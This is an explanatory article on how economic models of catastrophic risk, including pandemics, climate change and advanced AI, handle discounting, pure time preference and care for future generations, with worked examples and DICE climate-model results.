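# Discounting and care for future generations in economic models of catastrophic risk

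## How much to give up now to avert a later catastrophe

Economists use mathematical models of catastrophic risk to estimate how much people should give up now to avert a later catastrophe. A society can reduce the chance of a pandemic, a climate disaster, a nuclear war or an accident with advanced artificial intelligence, but only by using resources that people alive now could otherwise have enjoyed. Much of the benefit goes to people who live later. The estimate depends on both facts about the danger and assumptions about value.

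The discount rate is the most disputed of the assumptions about value. Discounting a future benefit means giving it less weight than the same benefit today. The reduction compounds every year, so small differences in the rate have large effects over a century. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) calculate in *Policymaking for Posterity* that at 3% a year, a dollar of benefit arriving in a hundred years is worth less than 6 cents now, and one arriving in two hundred years less than 0.4 cents. Two other assumptions can matter as much: how much living people care about future generations, and whether it is a loss at all if people who might have lived never do.

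### The rule for present effort

In the simplest version of the problem, an imagined planner decides how society uses its income, y. The planner devotes part of it, x, to present effort, which means income or consumption given up now to make a later catastrophe less likely or less severe. People consume the rest, c = y − x, and get welfare u(c) from it. Welfare rises with consumption, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

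The catastrophe can strike once, at the end of the period, with probability p(x), and more effort makes this probability smaller. If humanity escapes, it goes on to enjoy V, the value of the future: the total welfare, seen from today, that a catastrophe would destroy. If it does not escape, it gets nothing further. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sets the problem up in this way. The planner chooses x to make the following sum as large as possible:

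u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) V

(Jones writes the discount for the wait until the danger arrives as a separate factor; V as defined above already contains it.)

Suppose the planner considers giving up one more small unit of consumption. Present welfare falls by u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. The probability of catastrophe falls by −p′(x), a positive number because p slopes downward, and the planner gains that much probability of keeping V. As long as the gain is larger than the loss, the extra unit is worth giving up. The planner stops where the two are equal:

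u′(c) = −p′(x) V

The level of effort to avert a catastrophe is right when the utility lost by giving up one more unit of consumption equals the resulting fall in risk times the value of the future.

There is normally only one such point, because as x rises, each further sacrifice hurts more and reduces the risk by less. People have less left to consume, and the best opportunities to reduce the risk run out first. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) gives this second reason for assuming diminishing returns in its own model.

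The optimal amount to spend is zero when even the first unit of spending would reduce utility today by more than its expected benefit, that is, when u′(y) > −p′(0)V. Jones finds such cases mainly where the danger is small and spending does little to reduce it. Even a huge V does not justify spending by itself, because if spending cannot change the probability of catastrophe, p′ is zero and so is the optimal amount.

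Multiplying both sides of the rule by x and rearranging gives a form that separates the facts from the values:

x / c = ε × p × V / (u′(c) c)

Here ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The ratio of spending to consumption is the product of ε, the size of the risk, and the value of the future relative to present consumption. The first two are questions for engineers, epidemiologists and climate scientists, and discounting affects only the third.

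Wealth also affects this tradeoff, because a richer society has a lower u′(c) and so loses less welfare with each dollar it gives up. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write that "Safety is a luxury." In their model, technology makes people both richer and more dangerous to themselves. The planner at first gives up nothing for safety, because consumption is scarce and the future is not yet worth much. Later, the planner gives up a growing share of potential output.

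The rule applies to a risk that effort can reduce by degrees. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck instead measure willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption that society would sacrifice, "now and forever", to achieve an objective such as removing a threat. This can differ greatly from what society should spend. A society might be willing to give up a tenth of its consumption to remove a danger, and still be right to spend nothing on it because no available measure works. Martin and Pindyck also show that the willingness to pay to avert one catastrophe rises when others are possible, because the others lower expected consumption and so make each unit saved more valuable. A model with only one danger omits this effect.

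### Poorer people, or no people

A catastrophe may make future people poorer or prevent them from existing. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, observe that most economic work on catastrophes deals only with lost consumption. Their main counterexample is the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919, which killed some 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but hardly affected the survivors' consumption. Society should pay far more to avert the death of a given fraction of its members than to avert an equal percentage cut in everyone's consumption, because people facing the cut would give up only their least valuable consumption, while those who die lose all of theirs.

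A formula from the philosopher Toby Ord shows where each kind of loss enters V. Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, writes the value of the future as

V = ∫ d(t) n(t) u(t) dt

where n(t) is the number of people alive at time t, u(t) is the wellbeing of a representative person and d(t) is the weight that discounting leaves to that date. Impoverishment lowers u. Extinction sets n to zero from then on. (Adding up everyone's wellbeing is itself a disputed way to count future lives.)

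The discount rate that suits the first kind of loss is the wrong one for the second. For lost consumption economists use the consumption discount rate r, the yearly rate at which an extra unit of future consumption counts for less, whatever the reason:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. In the second term, ηg, g is the growth of consumption per head and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With η = 2, an extra dollar does a quarter as much good for someone twice as rich. Summers and Zeckhauser quote easily remembered values from the economist Martin Weitzman, with δ and g both 2% and η equal to 2. These make r 6% a year, so a dollar a century from now is worth about 0.3 cents today.

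Both terms of the discount rate apply if a warmer climate will cost someone in the next century a dollar, because that person will probably be richer than people today and will miss the dollar less. If the person will never exist, the loss is a whole life, and the wealth of that life is no reason to count it for less. The second term therefore drops out, leaving only δ and any chance that humanity would have died out anyway. On Weitzman's values, a unit of welfare a century away keeps about 14% of its weight, nearly fifty times what the dollar keeps. Growth may even raise V, since richer lives are better, but not without limit, because the usual utility function has a ceiling when η is above 1.

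Some losses lie in between, such as the loss of an unspoiled wilderness. Summers and Zeckhauser consider an environmental amenity of this kind that adds to people's welfare separately from the goods they consume. A policymaker can then take what people would pay for the amenity today and discount it at δ alone. The growth term is therefore right for things that future people can replace with their greater wealth, and extinction is the extreme case of a loss that wealth cannot replace.

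Summers and Zeckhauser's example of two comets isolates the effect of δ. Comet A has one chance in 100 of hitting the Earth in 100 years, comet B has one chance in 10 of hitting it in 400 years, and either would wipe out all sentient life. The government has one missile and must fire it now. Summers and Zeckhauser would aim at B and suspect that most readers would too, but the standard method selects A when δ is close to 1% or higher. B is ten times as likely to hit, and 300 extra years of discounting cancel that factor of ten when δ is about 0.77%, so the method selects B only at lower rates. Summers and Zeckhauser note that how rich people will be in either century hardly matters.

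It is harder to judge how bad a disaster is if it kills most people but not all. Alexandrie and Eden start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of no catastrophe, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. For the present generation, the difference between the first two is much larger than the difference between the last two. Parfit held that losing the last 1% matters more once all generations count equally, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. His conclusion assumes that the survivors of the 99% catastrophe would repopulate the Earth, and Alexandrie and Eden find that this depends on what governs birth rates. If natural resources limit the population, as Malthus believed, it recovers. If parents weigh the economic costs and benefits of having children, the population can stay smaller permanently. A catastrophe well short of extinction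 may therefore also prevent a great many people from ever existing.

### Two families of models

An integrated assessment model combines an economy with a climate to find the policy that gives the highest welfare. Production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces what later generations can produce, but cutting emissions reduces output now. An infinitely lived planner, an imagined decision-maker who stands in for all generations, chooses the path of saving and emission cuts with the largest discounted sum of utility. Because one planner stands in for everyone, δ represents both a person's impatience and the weight of later generations against earlier ones. The losses in these models are mostly losses of consumption, and Martin and Pindyck point out that climate studies generally concentrate on the most likely outcomes rather than improbable catastrophes. The same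 kind of planner can also face extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has no climate, but each year there is a chance M that humanity ends. The effort rule holds at each date when the planner makes any sacrifice: the utility lost through a little more safety equals the fall in that year's M times the value of civilisation from then on.

In an overlapping-generations model, people with finite lives are born at different dates, and their lives overlap. Typically the young work and save, while the old live on their savings and then die. Nobody lives to see the distant future, so the modeller has to specify separately how much people care about their own later years and how much they care about the unborn. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) extends the economist Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model of "perpetual youth", in which people face the same risk of death at every age. That risk alone is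 enough to make them discount the future at a constant rate, even if they are not impatient. Someone with a 2% chance of dying each year has reason to discount their own future consumption at 2%. But that risk is no reason to give less weight to the welfare of a child born in fifty years, who will be alive to enjoy it. V therefore has two parts: what the living stand to lose themselves, and whatever weight they give to their successors, the people who live and decide after them. Jones also splits V this way. His baseline estimates of spending on AI risk count only people already alive, and he adds future generations as a separate term.

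### One offer, two discount rates

The value of the future can depend heavily on δ, as a simple example shows. The figures are illustrative and don't come from a published model. Suppose that population and wellbeing stay constant forever, that there are no other dangers, and that a year of life is worth one year's consumption. V is then the sum of all future years, each weighted by e^(−δt), which equals 1/δ. At δ = 1.5% the future is worth about 67 years of consumption, and at δ = 0.1% it is worth 1,000.

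Now suppose that spending 1% of a year's income cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. The cost is 0.01 years of consumption, and the benefit is V divided by 10,000.

| Pure time preference δ | Value of the future V | Benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | 67 years | 0.0067 years | 0.01 years | Decline |
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 0.1 years | 0.01 years | Accept |

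The danger, the cost of the spending and its effect are the same in both rows, but the planners reach opposite decisions because their discount rates, 1.5% and 0.1%, fall on either side of the break-even rate of 1%. The rate also affects whose lives count most. At 1.5%, half of V comes from the next 46 years, largely from the lives of people already born. At 0.1%, the first half of V takes almost 700 years to accumulate, so nearly everyone who matters to the decision is unborn.

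If δ is exactly zero, the sum has no finite value, and any reduction in risk, however slight, would justify any sacrifice. Summers and Zeckhauser think it essential to avoid this result, although they would give the far future much more weight than ordinary discounting does. One way to avoid it is to discount for the chance that humanity will not survive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives this as one reason for a positive rate, and converts such rates into "population years", a measure of the future similar to the years in the table.

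The reversal in the decision also depends on the value placed on life, which is low in this example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calibrate their simulation so that a year of life today is worth about four times yearly consumption per head. With that figure, V is 267 years of consumption even at δ = 1.5%, the benefit is 0.027 years, and both planners accept. The break-even rate rises to 4%. The discount rate determines the decision only when the other terms of the rule leave it fairly close.

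Some choices do not depend on δ. Ord examines a gamble that either improves all future lives in the same proportion or ends in extinction, and there V appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The choice of how much effort to make now does depend on δ, because that effort reduces consumption today and its benefit is a share of V.

Discount rates both above and below the 1% threshold have serious defenders. Ord gives 1% a year as a typical default in economic analysis and reports that philosophers almost uniformly favour zero. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) surveys the debate. Even at 1%, by Ord's calculation, damage that begins in 500 years and then continues for a billion years counts for less than a single year of the same damage now.

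## Pure time preference and the arguments over it

A planner who discounts for time alone counts a life lived in 2500 for less than an equally good and equally certain life today. Pure time preference, δ, measures how steeply. Let d(t) be the weight that the planner gives to a unit of welfare t years from now, with d(0) = 1. Then

δ = −d′(t) / d(t)

which is the proportional rate at which the weight falls. If that rate is the same in every year, d(t) = e^(−δt). Several other reasons for giving less to the future also strengthen with time, and people who seem to disagree about δ often disagree about one of these.

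### What δ leaves out

Growth has its own term, ηg, in the consumption discount rate. The argument that later people need less help because they will be richer is about wealth, and it fails for anyone who is poor in a rich century. Parfit objected for this reason to discounting everyone born at a given date. Beard and Kaczmarek take the other side in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. They regard η as an empirical fact about how fast extra consumption stops adding to wellbeing, so they would let a concern for equality between generations raise δ instead. They reply to Parfit that the rich of a later century can help its poor more cheaply than people today can. But δ then changes with every growth forecast and no longer reflects time alone.

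A dollar invested at 5% grows to about 130 dollars in a century, so a project that turns it into 50 dollars of benefit over the same period is a poor one, whatever one's view of pure time preference. In an idealised market, the return on capital equals δ + ηg, and economists sometimes use this to infer δ. But the same return is consistent with many values of δ, depending on η. If capital earns 4% and consumption grows by 2%, δ is 2% when η is 1 and zero when η is 2.

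If a benefit may fail to arrive, the planner should multiply it by its probability. Doubt about growth itself works differently. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, give the standard correction when yearly growth varies at random with variance σ²:

r = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

The last term lowers the consumption discount rate without changing δ, because a prudent society saves more when it doesn't know how rich it will be.

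Future benefits may also be discounted because the people who would receive them may never exist. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a δ of 0.1% a year for this reason alone. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, compare the risk of a calamity that prevents people from receiving the benefit to the risk that a borrower defaults. They would count it as part of a project's uncertain payoff rather than as time preference.

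### The case for zero

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from an impartial point of view. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and put it down to weakness of imagination. (He was less severe elsewhere. Beard and Kaczmarek quote his remark that the eventual cooling of the world has a present value, "at compound discount", of almost nothing.)

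The argument needs three premises. The first is that a planner may give one person's welfare more weight than another's only if there is a morally relevant difference between them. The second is that a difference in date is not morally relevant in itself. The third is that the calculation already accounts separately for any relevant differences that tend to go with date, such as wealth or the chance of existing. If all three hold, the planner has no reason to set δ above zero.

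Most of the discussion concerns the second premise. The philosopher Simon Caney defends it by pointing out that living later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. Others compare time with space, since hardly anyone would give a stranger's welfare less weight for each kilometre of distance. In 1992, Tyler Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Any ordinary discount rate would give her dessert more weight than the death. The premise also does not depend on utilitarianism. John Rawls, the best-known critic of the British utilitarian tradition, found no grounds for pure time preference either, although the economist William Nordhaus attributed Stern's near-zero rate to that tradition.

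The first premise is more vulnerable. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, Mogensen observes that he cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that they have a lower moral status. His relationship to her justifies the difference, and comparing her merits with theirs would not reveal that justification. The argument therefore establishes a zero rate of pure time preference only for a planner who has no ties to anyone. It does not settle whether a government or a generation is such a planner.

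### One death now or many later

Compounding makes the cost of a positive rate easy to see. With δ constant, these are the numbers of later deaths that weigh as much as one death today:

| Pure time preference δ | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5% a year | 1.6 | 12 | 147 |
| 1.5% a year | 4.4 | 1,710 | 2.9 million |

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, thinks that no length of time makes one life today worth more than a billion lives later. Any constant rate of pure time preference above zero implies that some length of time does. At a rate of 1.5% it is just under 1,400 years, and at 0.1% it is about 20,700 years.

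Lloyd nevertheless defends time discounting, and his test case supports it. Someone trapped for life in a bunker can disarm one of two missiles. One will kill all 5,000 people in a town in five days, and the other will kill all 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd described the case to would save the 5,000. By simple arithmetic, that choice is consistent with any constant δ above about 0.26% a year. Lloyd also thinks Ramsey's diagnosis fits this case poorly, since 5,000 strangers today are not much easier to picture than 6,000 strangers later, especially if we stipulate that the two towns are alike. But his respondents were acquaintances rather than a sample, and it is hard to imagine seventy years in which nobody else might find the second missile.

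Larger surveys give mixed results. In 2003, Shane Frederick asked members of the public to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, and 64% called them equally bad. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a δ of about 1.2%. In another question, 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second programme saves more lives. Lloyd reads the study as modest support for discounting. Frederick suspected that people took the offer of such a trade as a hint that later lives should count for less, and that some doubted the later lives would really be saved. Answers that change this much with the wording are weak evidence for any particular rate, but the table is stronger evidence against a constant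 rate.

### The burden on the present

Economists have a different worry about zero, which is how much it would require of people now. Take the simplest model of growth, in which capital earns a constant return R forever. The best plan has consumption growing at (R − δ)/η a year, and to achieve this society must save the following share of its income:

s = (R − δ) / (ηR)

With δ = 0, every generation should save a share 1/η of its income, whatever the return. If η is 1.5, that share is two-thirds. Kenneth Arrow reached a figure at least this high and called it, as Mogensen reports, "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

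Even with a modest δ of 1.5%, and a return of 5%, the formula requires people to save 47% of their income. Lowering this to 20% would require a δ of 3.5%, and a death today would then outweigh about 30 deaths a century from now. With δ at zero, raising η to 3 lowers the required saving to a third of income. Mogensen also mentions different assumptions about technical progress as a way to reduce the sacrifice. The result that alarmed Arrow therefore depends on the whole model, and raising δ is only one way to avoid it.

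Parfit replied that if people believe no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, they should set that limit openly. He considered discounting a poor substitute because, once the benefits are far enough away, it would justify refusing trivial sacrifices as well as crushing ones.

### Sums that never end

Besides the worry about sacrifice, setting δ = 0 raises a technical problem. Suppose welfare is 1 in every future year, without end, under one policy and 2 under another. Both totals are infinite, so the planner cannot use them to show that the second policy is better. Ramsey avoided this problem by adding up each year's shortfall from "bliss", a level of welfare that further consumption cannot raise. That total can be finite if society approaches bliss quickly enough.

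A second difficulty arises even if the planner only wants to rank futures. Two conditions seem hard to give up. Equal treatment requires that a future remain exactly as good when two generations swap their levels of welfare. The Pareto condition requires that a future become better when one generation gains and none loses. Now consider a future with one unit of welfare for the first generation and none for anyone later:

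(1, 0, 0, 0, …)

Equal treatment makes the future (1, 0, 0, 0, …), in which only the first generation gets a unit of welfare, as good as (0, 1, 0, 0, …), and as good as a future in which only the millionth generation gets the unit. As the unit moves later, the future matches (0, 0, 0, 0, …) for longer. If the ranking is continuous, meaning that it cannot jump as two futures agree over ever longer stretches, then the original future must be no better than one with no welfare. This violates the Pareto condition, which ranks the original higher because one generation is better off and none is worse off.

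Peter Diamond published an impossibility result of this kind in 1965. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without continuity, economists' usual method of assigning a number to every endless future cannot satisfy both equal treatment and Pareto. A positive δ yields such numbers but violates equal treatment, because a unit in year t is then worth only e^(−δt). Tjalling Koopmans had already shown in 1960 that some impatience follows from a few formal conditions on how a planner ranks endless futures.

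None of these theorems gives a reason to think that later people matter less. They show that, with infinitely many generations, no way of scoring futures with numbers can satisfy both equal treatment and Pareto. A planner can keep both principles by ranking futures without scoring them, for example by preferring the future whose running total of welfare stays ahead from some date on. This rule ranks 2 units of welfare a year above 1 but leaves some other pairs of futures unranked.

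### What people want for themselves

A government might accept its citizens' impatience as given and set δ from market behaviour, without moral argument. Beard and Kaczmarek trace this descriptive view to Ramsey, who kept δ in his formulas partly because a society's long-run interest rate depends on how impatient its marginal saver is.

The post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the case for pure time preference is stronger within one person's life than across generations. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a basketball fan who wants the team to win soon rather than eight years later is better off with the earlier win. That preference may be groundless, but so is supporting the team at all, and both count toward the fan's welfare. When one person bears the burden and another gets the benefit,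 no single person's preference can settle the trade-off.

Private impatience also seems to be a poor guide to people's views on public policy. Lloyd cites a survey by Jacobs and Matthews in which respondents who were more impatient about their own affairs discounted the benefits of public policies less. Bechtel and colleagues found no correlation between private impatience and support for four policies aimed at the future. Interest rates that result from people saving for themselves are therefore little evidence of how much weight those people would give to later generations.

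Even if a planner did adopt people's own rates, the result would not be a constant δ. Brody and Hughston consider a population in which each person discounts at a constant rate but the rates differ, and they average the weights. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean L, the average weight after t years is

1 / (1 + Lt)

With a mean rate of 2%, welfare in 500 years has an average weight of 1/11. Someone who discounts at 2% would give it a weight of about 1/22,000. The weights given by impatient people shrink to almost nothing early on, so over long periods the average depends mainly on the most patient people.

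### Obligations to those who are near

Stern thought that only one ethical argument for a positive δ had any force. It rests on family ties, which the impartial planner lacks. People may, and perhaps must, favour their children over strangers, and they may also favour their grandchildren, though less. Each later generation is more distantly related to the living, so the living may give it less weight. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship, where kinship means whatever makes family ties matter, whether or not it is biological.

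The argument has limited scope when applied to a single person. To most citizens of a rich country, a poor stranger abroad today and one in 2150 are equally unrelated, so kinship gives no reason to prefer the one alive now. Mogensen responds by considering what present humanity should do together. He imagines that one mother's son, another mother's daughter, and a stranger to everyone are drowning, and that the mothers can save two of the three only by acting together. Neither mother has a special reason to save the other's child, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, the next generation are the children of people now alive, and no future person is a stranger to humanity as a whole. Mogensen leaves open how a group acquires reasons from its members' parenthood when the group itself is nobody's parent.

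Parfit had two objections. He thought that special ties make no difference when people inflict grave harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because most people would think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger. The other objection does more damage. Kinship adds something to the concern that is due to anyone, and only the addition can fade. If b(t) is the extra concern for descendants t years away, the weight is

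d(t) = (1 + b(t)) / (1 + b(0))

As b falls to zero, d levels off at 1/(1 + b(0)) and δ also falls to zero. A distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger does today. Discounting people's welfare 500 years from now at 1.5% a year would require the living to value one of their own above 1,710 strangers, which Mogensen regards as excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight given to future people should never drop below 1/500.

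Kinship therefore does not support a constant yearly rate. Strictly, it does not support any yearly rate, since siblings born ten years apart are equally close to their parents. The weight would naturally drop from one generation to the next, which a smooth rate can only approximate. Suppose the weight halves with every generation of 30 years. At first this is roughly equivalent to a δ of 2.3%, well above what Nordhaus uses. After about nine generations, or 270 years, the weight reaches Mogensen's minimum and stays there. If humanity then lasts a billion years at a constant size and level of welfare, V is about 2 million years of today's consumption, on the earlier assumption that a year of life is worth a year's consumption. With a constant δ of 1.5%, V is 67 years of consumption. Mogensen accepts that on his view the living may owe their descendants very great sacrifices. He also thinks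 that morality requires much less partiality than it permits, so a generation that wished to discount less than this would usually do no wrong.

Lloyd defines an agent's region of moral concern as the part of space and time that the agent can still affect. Two people who live close together in time share more of this region, and with it a burden of responsibility, than two who live centuries apart. He argues that this shared burden strengthens their duties to each other, much as friendship does. Unlike kinship, this tie weakens continuously with distance in time, but it too rests on a general duty to save anyone, so Lloyd's weights also level off above zero. Lloyd does not define the degree of overlap between two people's regions, a gap he partly admits. If the future is very long, a person today and a person seventy years from now can affect almost exactly the same events, and it is hard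 to see how so small a difference could outweigh a thousand lives in the bunker. The argument also gives no reason to discount the welfare of beings that are not moral agents, such as animals.

A discount rate that falls with distance leads planners to depart from their own plans. Brody and Hughston show that if the weight on a benefit depends only on how far away it is, the planner's later choices will agree with the original plan only when δ is constant. Mogensen does not think that societies are obliged to be consistent in this way, because they consist of different people at different times, and each generation has its own children to favour. Lloyd offers the analogy of a man who has reason today to endow his wife's museum forever, but knows that after her death he will have reason to fund a second wife's cancer research instead.

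### What the experts recommend

Between May and November 2014, Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on social discounting in leading journals since 2000. They approached 627 potential experts, and 185 gave figures. They asked respondents to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects with effects across generations, and to recommend a single long-term, global value for each part of the discount rate.

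| | Median | Mean | Range | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference δ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% | 180 |
| Elasticity of marginal utility η | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 | 173 |
| Growth g | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2 to 5% | 181 |
| Recommended discount rate r | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% | 181 |

Zero was the most common answer for δ, and 38% of the experts chose a value between 0 and 0.1%. Drupp and colleagues concluded that there was no broad consensus for a rate at or near zero, contrary to what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported that year. The question did not separate time preference from the chance of extinction, so some of the small positive answers may reflect only the chance of extinction. The experts also disagreed about how to set the overall rate. The median respondent would give moral considerations 70% of the weight and forecasts of financial returns 30%.

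The economists agreed much more closely on the overall discount rate than on δ, with over three-quarters finding 2% acceptable. This agreement is useful for evaluating a catastrophe that destroys consumption, but the growth term drops out in the case of extinction, so the spread in their values of δ has large consequences. The planner offered a small cut in extinction risk for 1% of a year's income would accept at the economists' median δ and decline at their mean.

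Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put similar questions to philosophers with expertise in discounting. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, 29 took part. As a group they strongly supported an overall rate of 2%, as the economists had. An earlier version of the study, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* (2022), also describes the two groups' values for the components of the rate as surprisingly similar. That similarity is hard to reconcile with Ord's report that philosophers almost uniformly favour a δ of zero, but a sample of 29 is too small to overturn his report. The two groups reached 2% for different reasons, and the philosophers argued more strongly than the economists for alternatives to the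 standard utilitarian calculation.

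## Discounting in integrated assessment models of climate change

The 2% that economists and philosophers both support lies between the rates in the two best-known economic analyses of climate change. The 2006 Stern Review discounted future consumption at about 1.4% a year and called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus's DICE model (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) used a rate of about 5.5% at the time, and Nordhaus concluded from it that cuts should start small and grow. Both rates come from the same formula, r = δ + ηg, called the Ramsey rule.

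### The Ramsey rule at work

Suppose a planner gives up a little consumption today to provide some in year t. An extra unit in year t adds u′(c(t)) to the welfare of whoever receives it, and pure time preference shrinks this by e^(−δt). Compared with a unit today, it is therefore worth

e^(−δt) × u′(c(t)) / u′(c(0))

In the usual utility function u′(c) = c^(−η), so marginal utility falls by about η% when consumption rises by 1%. If consumption per head grows at a steady rate g, it is e^(gt) times as large in year t as today, and the ratio of marginal utilities is e^(−ηgt). The weight on the future unit becomes

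e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

which is the weight that a constant discount rate of δ + ηg would give.

Stern set the rate of pure time preference (δ) at 0.1% and the elasticity of marginal utility (η) at 1, with consumption growth of 1.3%, so the discount rate (r) was 1.4%. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, with growth of about 2%, so r was 5.5%. With Stern's parameters, preventing $1 million of damage 100 years from now is worth $247,000 today, and preventing the same damage 200 years from now is worth $61,000. With Nordhaus's parameters, the figures are $4,100 and $17.

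δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, although people often describe the disagreement as one about δ. With Stern's δ and his own growth term, Nordhaus would still have discounted at 4.1%. He made this point himself in 2007 by putting Stern's values into DICE, which raised the optimal carbon price for 2015 about tenfold. He then kept Stern's δ but raised η to about 3, so that the model matched market returns again, and the price fell almost to its original level.

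### Carbon prices and warming in DICE

In DICE, warming destroys a share of output that rises with the square of the temperature. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the share cut. Economists usually summarize the result with the social cost of carbon, the discounted value of all consumption lost because of one more tonne of carbon dioxide. When policy is optimal, the carbon price equals the social cost of carbon.

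In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) present DICE-2023, the newest version of the model. They estimate damage at 3.1% of output for 3 °C of warming, nearly twice as much as in the 2016 version. Their discount rate starts at 4.5%, more than three times Stern's, and declines over time, but its components have changed since 2007. The model's code now sets δ at 0.1%, the same as Stern's value, and η at 0.95, close to Stern's. A risk premium adds a further 2.5 percentage points, because Barrage and Nordhaus assume that investments in climate policy share half of the risk of ordinary investments.

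Barrage and Nordhaus also ran the model at constant discount rates from 1% to 5%. The table combines their estimates of the social cost of carbon with the official emissions and temperature results in DICEModel.jl's *DICE2023 (single region) Results*, the documentation for an open-source copy of the model. Prices are in 2019 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, and warming is relative to 1765.

| Discount rate r | Social cost of carbon, 2025 | Emissions avoided in 2050 | Warming in 2100 | Warming in 2150 |
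|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $571 | 72% | 1.8 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 2% | $207 | 66% | 2.1 °C | 1.7 °C |
| 3% | $102 | 47% | 2.5 °C | 2.3 °C |
| 4% | $58 | 36% | 2.8 °C | 2.8 °C |
| 5% | $37 | 29% | 2.9 °C | 3.2 °C |
| Standard (4.5%, declining) | $59 | 39% | 2.6 °C | 2.3 °C |

Under current policies, the model projects 3.6 °C of warming by 2100, so even the planner who discounts at 5% would do much more than governments do now.

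From the highest discount rate to the lowest, the social cost of carbon rises fifteenfold, but warming in 2100 falls by only 1.1 °C. One reason is that the last tonnes of emissions are the most expensive to avoid. Another is that the model lets the share of emissions avoided rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years, and a planner using a 1% discount rate cuts emissions as fast as this limit allows until 2050. Present effort varies far more than temperature does. The cost of cutting emissions rises with the share avoided to the power 2.6, so avoiding 72% in 2050 takes more than ten times as large a share of output as avoiding 29%.

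These runs vary r rather than δ alone. In an earlier draft of the study, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) explain that they adjusted the preference parameters to reach each rate. But δ enters r one for one, so moving up a row has roughly the same effect as lowering δ by one percentage point while η and growth stay the same. Lowering r from 3% to 2% doubles the social cost of carbon and reduces warming in 2100 by 0.4 °C.

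*Meta-emulation* (2025) estimates the effect of δ by itself by fitting a statistical model to published values of the social cost of carbon from many models. It finds that an extra percentage point of δ lowers the median by $66 per tonne of carbon, or about $18 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the 95th percentile by about $90 per tonne of carbon dioxide. High estimates depend more on δ because much of the damage behind them lies in the distant future, where uncertainty is greatest.

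Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add an AI sector to DICE-2023 and replace its changing discount rate with a constant δ. In one version, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per head grows by about 2.1% a year. In the other, AI starts a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100. The table gives the optimal carbon price in 2025 and the peak global temperature.

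| Source of δ and η | δ | η | Modest AI: price | Modest AI: peak | Revolutionary AI: price | Revolutionary AI: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | $118 | 2.4 °C | $76 | 2.6 °C |
| Economists' mean | 1.1% | 1.35 | $53 | 3.0 °C | $36 | 3.3 °C |
| Nordhaus, DICE-2016 | 1.5% | 1.45 | $40 | 3.3 °C | $29 | 3.5 °C |

The philosophers' mean values from the survey by Nesje and colleagues give prices of $55 and $37, almost the same as the economists'. Stern's values more than double the economists' price. With growth of 2.1%, they lower the discount rate r from 3.9% to 2.2%. The change in δ accounts for one percentage point of that drop, and the change in η accounts for the other 0.7.

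For every choice of δ and η, revolutionary AI lowers today's carbon price even though it leads to more warming. This is partly because faster growth raises r in the Ramsey rule. By 2100, the carbon price is higher with revolutionary AI. Using the economists' values, it is $557, compared with $291 with modest AI.

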